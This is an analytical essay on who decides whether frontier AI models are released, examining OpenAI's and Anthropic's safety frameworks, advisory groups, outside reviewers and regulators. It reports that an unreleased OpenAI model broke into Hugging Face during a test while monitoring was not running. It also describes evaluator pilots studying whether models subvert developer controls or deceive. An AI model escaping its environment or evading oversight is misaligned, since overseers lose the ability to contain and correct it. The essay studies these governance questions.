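Thompson's view supports part of the case for executives. A chief executive who has to read the testers' objections before approving a release can't easily claim ignorance later. But his view doesn't excuse the experts who advise. A tester who softened a finding to please a manager would share responsibility for the harm, as would a manager who removed the tester's caveats from a slide. Companies that follow his reasoning would record who knew what and who recommended what, whichever group makes the final decision.

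A company could make a safety officer as accountable as a chief executive by giving the officer the release decision, publishing their name and letting the board dismiss them for bad judgment. Supporters of executive control can reply that an officer who answers for delays as well as disasters has to weigh benefits against risks, and so is in effect an executive. The two sides would then disagree mainly about what training and incentives the person in charge should have.

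### What rivals would do

Testers can estimate a model's capabilities, but the effect of holding it back depends on what other companies do. If a careful developer waits and a less careful one releases a similar model, the public may face nearly the same danger with worse safeguards, and the careful developer may have less money for safety research. Executives usually know more than testers about customers, governments and competitors' plans, and supporters of executive control think the decision should take this knowledge into account.

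The argument can apply even to companies that care only about the public good. Suppose two such companies have similar models, and serious harm would mean a loss of 100. The probability of that harm is 1.5% if one company releases its model and 2% if both do. The second release adds less benefit than the first because the two models would serve many of the same people.

| Who releases | Benefit to society | Expected harm | Net result |
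|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One company | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both companies | 1.6 | 2 | −0.4 |

Society does best if neither company releases. But a company that is sure its rival will release gets −0.5 if it waits and −0.4 if it releases, so it should release. If each expects this of the other, both release, although both would have preferred that neither did. If each believed the other's promise to wait, that would be enough to stop them. But if they also earn money from a release, either might break the promise, so they would need someone to check on them and penalise cheating.

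On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their argument that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. As an example, they said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

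Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal could therefore help two companies that already wanted to wait and only needed reassurance that the other would too, but it would do much less to restrain a company that gained from cheating.

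The measure also has problems. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who first suggested the measure, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores because the company calculated them on its own private code. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that limiting this score alone would have serious drawbacks. The score reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so a developer could stay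 under the limit and still make its models much more capable.

A perfect score could show that a model had reached a limit, but it would leave most of the release decision open, because someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman want the first such judgment to depend on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Technical experts would have to assess that, and they would be needed for shared limits as much as they are for company policies.

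### When the appeal to rivals proves too much

A company can nearly always point to a competitor it believes is less careful. If that were enough to justify a release, almost any model could be released, however dangerous. Each company can make this argument about the others, and OpenAI's policy has a clause about rivals' releases. Thompson would not accept the excuse, since he thought people remain responsible for what they do even if somebody else would have done it.

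The argument is easier to test if the executive has to say which competitor is about to release a comparable model, when, and how much of the danger would exist anyway. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a two-month delay for safety work won't let that rival release first. An executive who says that a rival will launch within weeks has made a prediction that the board can check.

Recent events also suggest that companies have more room to hold back than the argument implies. On the day Altman and Brockman made their proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several steps his company would take alone. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Landymore (2026) adds in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that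 it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. It is too early to know how much these delays will harm Anthropic, but they show that a leading developer can wait without first getting its rivals to agree.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that caution can put pressure on competitors. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He concedes that a company has more influence when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more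 sceptical. He thinks Anthropic's example draws others into both the race to the top and the race to get ahead, and that the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low. The evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in believing it.

Concern about rivals doesn't clearly favour executives over experts. Executives know more about the competition, but they also feel its pressure most, and a company could share their knowledge with an expert panel. The panel could then ask how much a release would add to the danger, given what rivals were likely to do.

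### By what right do executives accept risk for the public?

Neither technical skill nor business skill gives anyone the right to decide how much danger strangers should face. A political leader of the kind Weber described answers to a parliament or to voters, who include many of the people affected by the leader's decisions. A chief executive answers to a board, which usually answers to shareholders. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm cannot dismiss the executive or the board.

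Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes Altman from 2017 as wanting the organisation to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". But humanity has no way to call a meeting or remove a director, so in practice someone has to act on its behalf. If the board does, its members need to be independent enough to refuse a profitable launch.

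A second difficulty is that accountability may come too late. An executive can lose a job, a fortune and perhaps their liberty, but these penalties are no larger for a disaster that kills a million people than for one that kills a thousand. They also deter less if nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, or if the damage is so widespread that courts stop working normally. Since the company bears only part of the loss, its break-even probability of disaster can be far higher than society's, as in the earlier example. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but denies that liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks the incentives are misaligned.

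Supporters of executive control can answer that a board can hold an executive to account by demanding reasons before the launch, without waiting for a catastrophe. In the example where experts put p between 0.5% and 2%, an executive who wants to release the model is making a claim about the size of the loss. With a benefit of 1, release makes sense only if the loss is below 50 when p is 2%, or below 200 when p is 0.5%. The board can ask which figure the executive is using and why, and then ask an epidemiologist whether it is plausible. It can also examine near misses and models that the company had to withdraw, which are far more common than disasters.

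Leaving the decision to executives and boards works only if directors understand the answers they are given and are willing to refuse a release. Experts must also be able to reach the board directly. Good executive control therefore needs many of the protections that supporters of expert control ask for, such as full reports and a record of dissent.

### Letting legislatures set the acceptable level

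If neither experts nor executives have a good claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, elected legislatures may have a better one. They answer to many of the people at risk, and they already settle similar questions about roads, medicines and power stations. Some executives agree in principle. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called for the public to decide the limits on very powerful systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In their 2026 proposal, Altman and Brockman again left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, although Faisal observes that they did not mention government involvement.

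The main practical objection to having a legislature rule on each model is speed. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from a toy to something enormously powerful in that time. A legislature could instead set an acceptable level of risk once and leave others to apply it. Douglas describes how US agencies had set the acceptable lifetime risk of cancer at one in a million for chemicals that damage DNA, and didn't need a new law for each chemical.

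If the legal limit were 0.1%, the experts' range of 0.5% to 2% would rule out release, and neither the testers nor the chief executive would have to put a value on a life. A limit of 1% would fall inside the range, so the law would also have to specify which estimate to use. It might use the upper end, which would forbid the release, or the average, which would need a rule for combining the experts' opinions.

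Under such a law, executives could still refuse a release that the law allowed, and they would choose how to reduce the risk. Amodei's proposals for legislation include risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can raise, and that a company shouldn't escape liability merely by complying.

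Experts would keep their influence under a legal limit too. Regulators in Maine changed their dioxin rules after seven pathologists re-examined old slides, with no new experiment. A law capping the risk from AI models would likewise depend on how testers graded borderline answers and how many questions they asked, and legislators would need to decide who checks those choices.

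## OpenAI: an advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides

At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do, and the chief executive makes the decision. The rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. They cover only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

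### Two reports and a recommendation

Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it would make an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert develop a novel pathogen. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

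Staff begin with automated tests and decide beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a skilled attacker could get out of it. They treat the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may find better methods later. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The SAG considers both the scores and how reliable the tests were. It can then conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attacks by hired specialists.

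The next stage is a Safeguards Report, which lists how the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each harm, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any missing information. For a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, the report might include the claims that the model refuses such requests, that monitoring catches people who get round the refusals, and that identity checks stop banned users from coming back. Testers would need evidence for each claim, such as how often hired attackers succeeded and how quickly the company fixed a newly discovered way round the safeguards.

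After reading this report, the SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but does not say what probability would be low enough. If the SAG believed that a release carried a 0.3% chance of severe harm, the framework would let it find the safeguards either sufficient or insufficient. The SAG therefore has to judge how much risk is tolerable, as well as assess the technical evidence, before the chief executive also judges how much risk is tolerable.

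### Advice that the chief executive can reject or skip

The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to release a model and whether to accept any residual risk. The SAG can make formal recommendations, but several clauses weaken its position.

The chief executive or a designee appoints the SAG's members and chair, and can reappoint members when their one-year terms end. A chief executive could therefore remove a troublesome member by letting the term expire. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the framework doesn't require a vote or a minority report, so the SAG could recommend a release that most of its members opposed.

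The chief executive may also decide without the SAG. The framework says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster", meaning to block a decision by prolonging the debate. Without this clause, the SAG could veto a release by repeatedly using its right to ask for more evaluation. But the clause isn't limited to repeated requests, missed deadlines or emergencies, so as written it would let the chief executive approve a release before the SAG had finished its review. A narrower clause could have given the group a fixed number of days to respond.

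The SAG has more power earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, so it influences what testers look for. It also has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and a model outside the framework needs neither report.

The framework is unclear about what happens when the chief executive and the SAG disagree over safeguards. It forbids the release of a High model until the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether they do, but it also lets the chief executive reject the SAG's recommendations. If the chief executive released a model whose safeguards the SAG had found insufficient, the SAG's members could say that the company had broken its own rule, and the chief executive could reply that the safeguards were sufficient in the chief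 executive's own judgment. The SAG would have a veto over High models if its finding were binding, but otherwise the rule prevents a release only when the chief executive agrees that the safeguards are insufficient.

The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. In the December 2023 beta, the SAG sent its reports to the company's leadership and the board at the same time. Under version 2, its recommendations go to the leadership, and the committee gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports. The change matters most when directors don't know that anything is wrong, because they may have no reason to request a report that might reveal the problem.

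The beta also had a firmer rule on release. It rated models low, medium, high or critical, and barred the release of any that still scored above medium once safeguards were in place. Version 2 dropped the two lower ratings and stopped repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method OpenAI now calls flawed. The change makes sense because a model that refuses every dangerous question in a test will score well until someone finds a way round the refusals. But release now depends on whether people consider the safeguards sufficient rather than on a rating, so both the SAG and the chief executive have more discretion.

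### Speed, responsibility and recorded reasons

The best argument for this design is that somebody can always act. OpenAI says it now releases better models more often, and an advisory group that could stall would hold up harmless releases along with dangerous ones. The chief executive can also withdraw a model without waiting for the SAG, and the framework has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. However, OpenAI could keep most of this benefit by letting the chief executive stop a release alone but not approve one without the SAG's opinion. Delay does much less harm when the company is deciding whether to launch than when it is responding to an attack.

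The framework also makes one person answerable, much as Weber wanted political leaders to be, by giving the chief executive the job of accepting residual risk. The option to designate someone else weakens this accountability, since the framework doesn't restrict who the designee can be or require OpenAI to publish the name.

OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that reach the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. For major releases, the company also publishes its test results and the reasoning for its decision, redacting information where it considers this necessary.

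OpenAI doesn't have to publish the SAG's recommendation, so an employee might learn that the chief executive had overruled the group while the public did not. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, but overruling the SAG isn't a violation in itself. With each release, OpenAI could state in one sentence whether the SAG had recommended it. This would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Over several years, it would show how often the chief executive followed the group's advice, which is the main thing an outsider would need to know to judge whether an advisory group is enough.

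### When a rival releases first

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

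The clause concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's model, strict filters on OpenAI's model may inconvenience biologists and security staff while preventing few attacks.

Suppose the rival's model creates a 2% chance of a serious attack in a year. Releasing OpenAI's model would raise the total to 2.1% with its usual safeguards and to 2.2% with weaker ones. An executive might call the extra 0.1 percentage points negligible beside the existing 2%. A critic could reply that OpenAI had doubled its own contribution. The framework doesn't define what counts as a meaningful increase, so both could claim to be applying the first condition correctly.

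OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI scored 8 and the rival 4, OpenAI could go down to 5 but not to 4. If the rival later fell to 2, OpenAI could go down to 3. The condition therefore allows OpenAI to become the second least careful developer, but not the least careful. Only the first condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a reckless rival.

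Publicity is the better protection, because competitors, researchers and journalists could dispute OpenAI's account of what the rival had done. But the SAG also takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that this affected the result. The SAG could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor without OpenAI invoking the marginal-risk clause.

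### A second framework for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document applies to smaller disasters, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in property losses. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

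OpenAI commits to writing down why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. For example, if the justification assumed that attackers would need weeks to defeat a filter, it would no longer hold once someone did it in a day. These written conditions give a board something more definite to check after a release than a statement that the risk is low. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and outside experts contribute recommendations.

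The framework also gives a role to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of the company's most capable models in the European Union. Its directors oversee systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from such models, "for EU purposes". However, the framework refers to a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, and under that document the chief executive decides. The framework gives the Irish directors no express veto and doesn't state whether they could keep a model out of Europe after the chief executive had approved it.

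The two documents also have different procedures for changes. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changing the governance framework, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board for oversight. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the usual decision process. The chief executive therefore has the final say on the rules as well as the releases they govern, unless the board steps in.

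### The rewrite of 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company said that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the preceding weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, one of the company's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and early evidence suggested that the upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

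The break-in exposed a weakness that arises before the SAG can advise the chief executive. OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model still in development comes up for review if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release, so a model that the forecasters underestimate may never reach the SAG. Since August, OpenAI has required the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% extra computing power, for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol. This fixed requirement depends less on correctly predicting what a particular model will do.

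In Version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the company's earlier post about the 2025 update when referring to the framework.

For Critical models, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so a chief executive who wanted to resume could approve a weak one. But the company paused work on Astra after its early findings and held back its largest planned training run. These pauses are some evidence that a threshold can change what a developer does even when the developer sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

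It is unclear whether OpenAI has issued the new version yet, or whether it will change who decides. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. The aim is a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. Someone would have to accept or reject each case, which would again raise the question of whether experts or executives should decide, this time months before release.

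OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, also covers safety both before and after a model's release. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, or closed computing environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, it guards against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale. If OpenAI makes more of its important safety choices during training and internal use, control over the final release will matter less than it did when the company wrote the 2023 beta.

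### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

The SAG depends on other people to write its reports, and in August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial and admitted that she should have asked the company for comment before publishing. A spokesperson told her, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story.

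The two accounts agree on much of the arrangement. Senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says its research leaders for those subjects and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The accounts differ mainly on whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team.

Constantin is concerned that no single team now has a full view of the risks. That would be a loss if nobody combined the specialists' separate estimates, but the head of safety or the SAG could still do so. Under the framework, the SAG is to assess capability levels and residual risk in the tracked categories, but it has no instruction to combine the risks into a total. The reorganisation has therefore made the SAG's work more important without giving the group more power.

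### Outside assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part in a pilot. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the other two organisations.

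| Organisation | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site, with insights for the company and the public |
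| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some findings |

The assessors can see material that outside testers usually can't, including unreleased models and training records. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to leave out a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

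Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values interviews because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but agrees that the access isn't what Altman pledged.

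The pilot concentrates on training and internal use, and its published terms give the assessors no vote on a release. Their influence will depend partly on when they can publish. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but the public may then read about a problem after the chief executive has made the release decision it might have affected. Apollo has the right to explain in public what it was unable to examine, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't give to members of the SAG.

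## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI assign the decision

At OpenAI, the chief executive can reject or skip the safety advisers' recommendation. Anthropic's policy names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer as the decision-makers. At Google DeepMind, a review forum approves releases. Meta and Microsoft have given the decision to senior managers, and xAI relies heavily on numerical limits for test results.

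### Two decision-makers at Anthropic

Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Under version 2, from October 2024, staff set out their evidence in a Capability Report, which went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3, from February 2026, introduced the Risk Report, which covers every publicly released model and some used only by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also stopped promising to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did.

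Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, as of November, the latest entry on the company's policy page was the August Risk Report.

Under version 3.4, experts on each subject assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other staff look for gaps and weak reasoning, and Anthropic usually also consults trusted outsiders. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the officer, who judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They approve the report first and only then have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects part of the board.

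The board and the trust get a vote in one situation, when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Both must then approve the report, so either can block it. But the officer makes the judgment calls in interpreting Anthropic's policy, and so would probably decide whether the argument had played a major role. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases requires a public acknowledgement but no such vote.

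Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with every model. For launches between reports, the policy makes the officer responsible for approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", so an officer who refused could block a launch that the chief executive wanted. This veto is weak if the chief executive can replace the officer at will, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer. It also sets no term of office and has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two.

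### An officer who co-founded the company

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, was the officer in November 2026, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, has also held the post. A co-founder with a scientific background can read the evidence without relying on a summary, and is harder to push aside than an employee hired for the job. This partly answers the objection that executives may hear a technical caveat but be unable to weigh it.

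A co-founder is a weaker check on the company's financial interests. Founders usually own a large share of their company, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there, but the policy has no such rule for the officer, who has much more power.

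The officer also receives reports of possible violations and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to the policy. Anthropic limits these powers in several ways. Staff can report a violation to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and they must be able to take a complaint about the officer to a board member. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, whereas OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on the Preparedness Framework unless the board steps in. Anthropic could keep the benefits of an expert officer and gain more independence by letting the trust appoint and dismiss that person.

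### When outsiders review the evidence

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

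Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. A critical review could still persuade the board to intervene or lead to a better report next time, but reviewers have no vote on a release.

In an early review, METR (2026) examined the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey of how the company's staff used its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It judged the report's evidence inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review came out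 in May, too late to inform the original decision, but it could still improve the argument for a release.

Reviewers' independence also depends on their contracts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. METR takes donations, and AI companies do not pay it, but Chan and Huamani note that they give it access to their models and free usage, which it also needs for its own research.

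### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

A revealing test of these arrangements began with the August Risk Report. Anthropic can meet its capability threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to speed progress up further.

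In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the company would make two years' progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making each researcher twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the pace, because experiments may still have to wait for computing power.

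Anthropic revised this threshold in version 3.4, one week before the 15 July date on which the August report assessed its models. The revision clarified that AI would not meet the threshold by merely making up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define. The explanation is plausible, but the episode shows that the people who apply a threshold can also propose changes to it shortly before they use it.

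In its published August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year (9^1.97), compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

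METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR therefore mainly criticised the public report for making a borderline result look clearer than it was.

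METR separately estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Measurement alone therefore couldn't establish whether the company had passed the threshold of 2. Someone had to decide whether it would be worse to declare the threshold met too early or too late, a judgment much like the ones Douglas found in research on dioxins.

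Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the public evidence the next day and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's expected pace.

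### What METR could change

METR gave the public a more accurate account of the August report and showed how close its estimate was to the threshold. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to state whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR may have influenced the determination, since it had been examining internal data and interviewing staff since August. But Anthropic warned on 2 November, three days before METR published, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so the order of events isn't evidence that METR's findings changed the company's mind.

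METR couldn't make the determination itself or publish the evidence others would need to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a legitimate safety concern, but a company could also give the same reason to protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

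A committee of the British Parliament also tried to see the evidence and failed. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to the committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a reason for keeping information from competitors isn't necessarily a reason for keeping it from legislators who can read it in private.

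Meeting the threshold doesn't in itself oblige Anthropic to stop a release. Instead, the company plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and systematically test its models' alignment. It commits to delaying its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it would delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It would also delay if all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. In both cases, Anthropic has to judge what its competitors are doing, often with little information.

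The determination also leaves it unclear when outside review becomes compulsory. The rule applies to a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic based its determination on future models and the company's overall pace. If it says that no current model has crossed the threshold, it could argue that the rule doesn't apply yet. Its plans for this threshold do include outside review of its Risk Reports, and the trust could request a review anyway. Anthropic could settle the question by treating the November determination as enough to trigger the rule.

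### Google DeepMind's launch forum

Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026). These are the points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company needs a safety case before general release. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, "an appropriate corporate governance body" has the power to approve the safety case.

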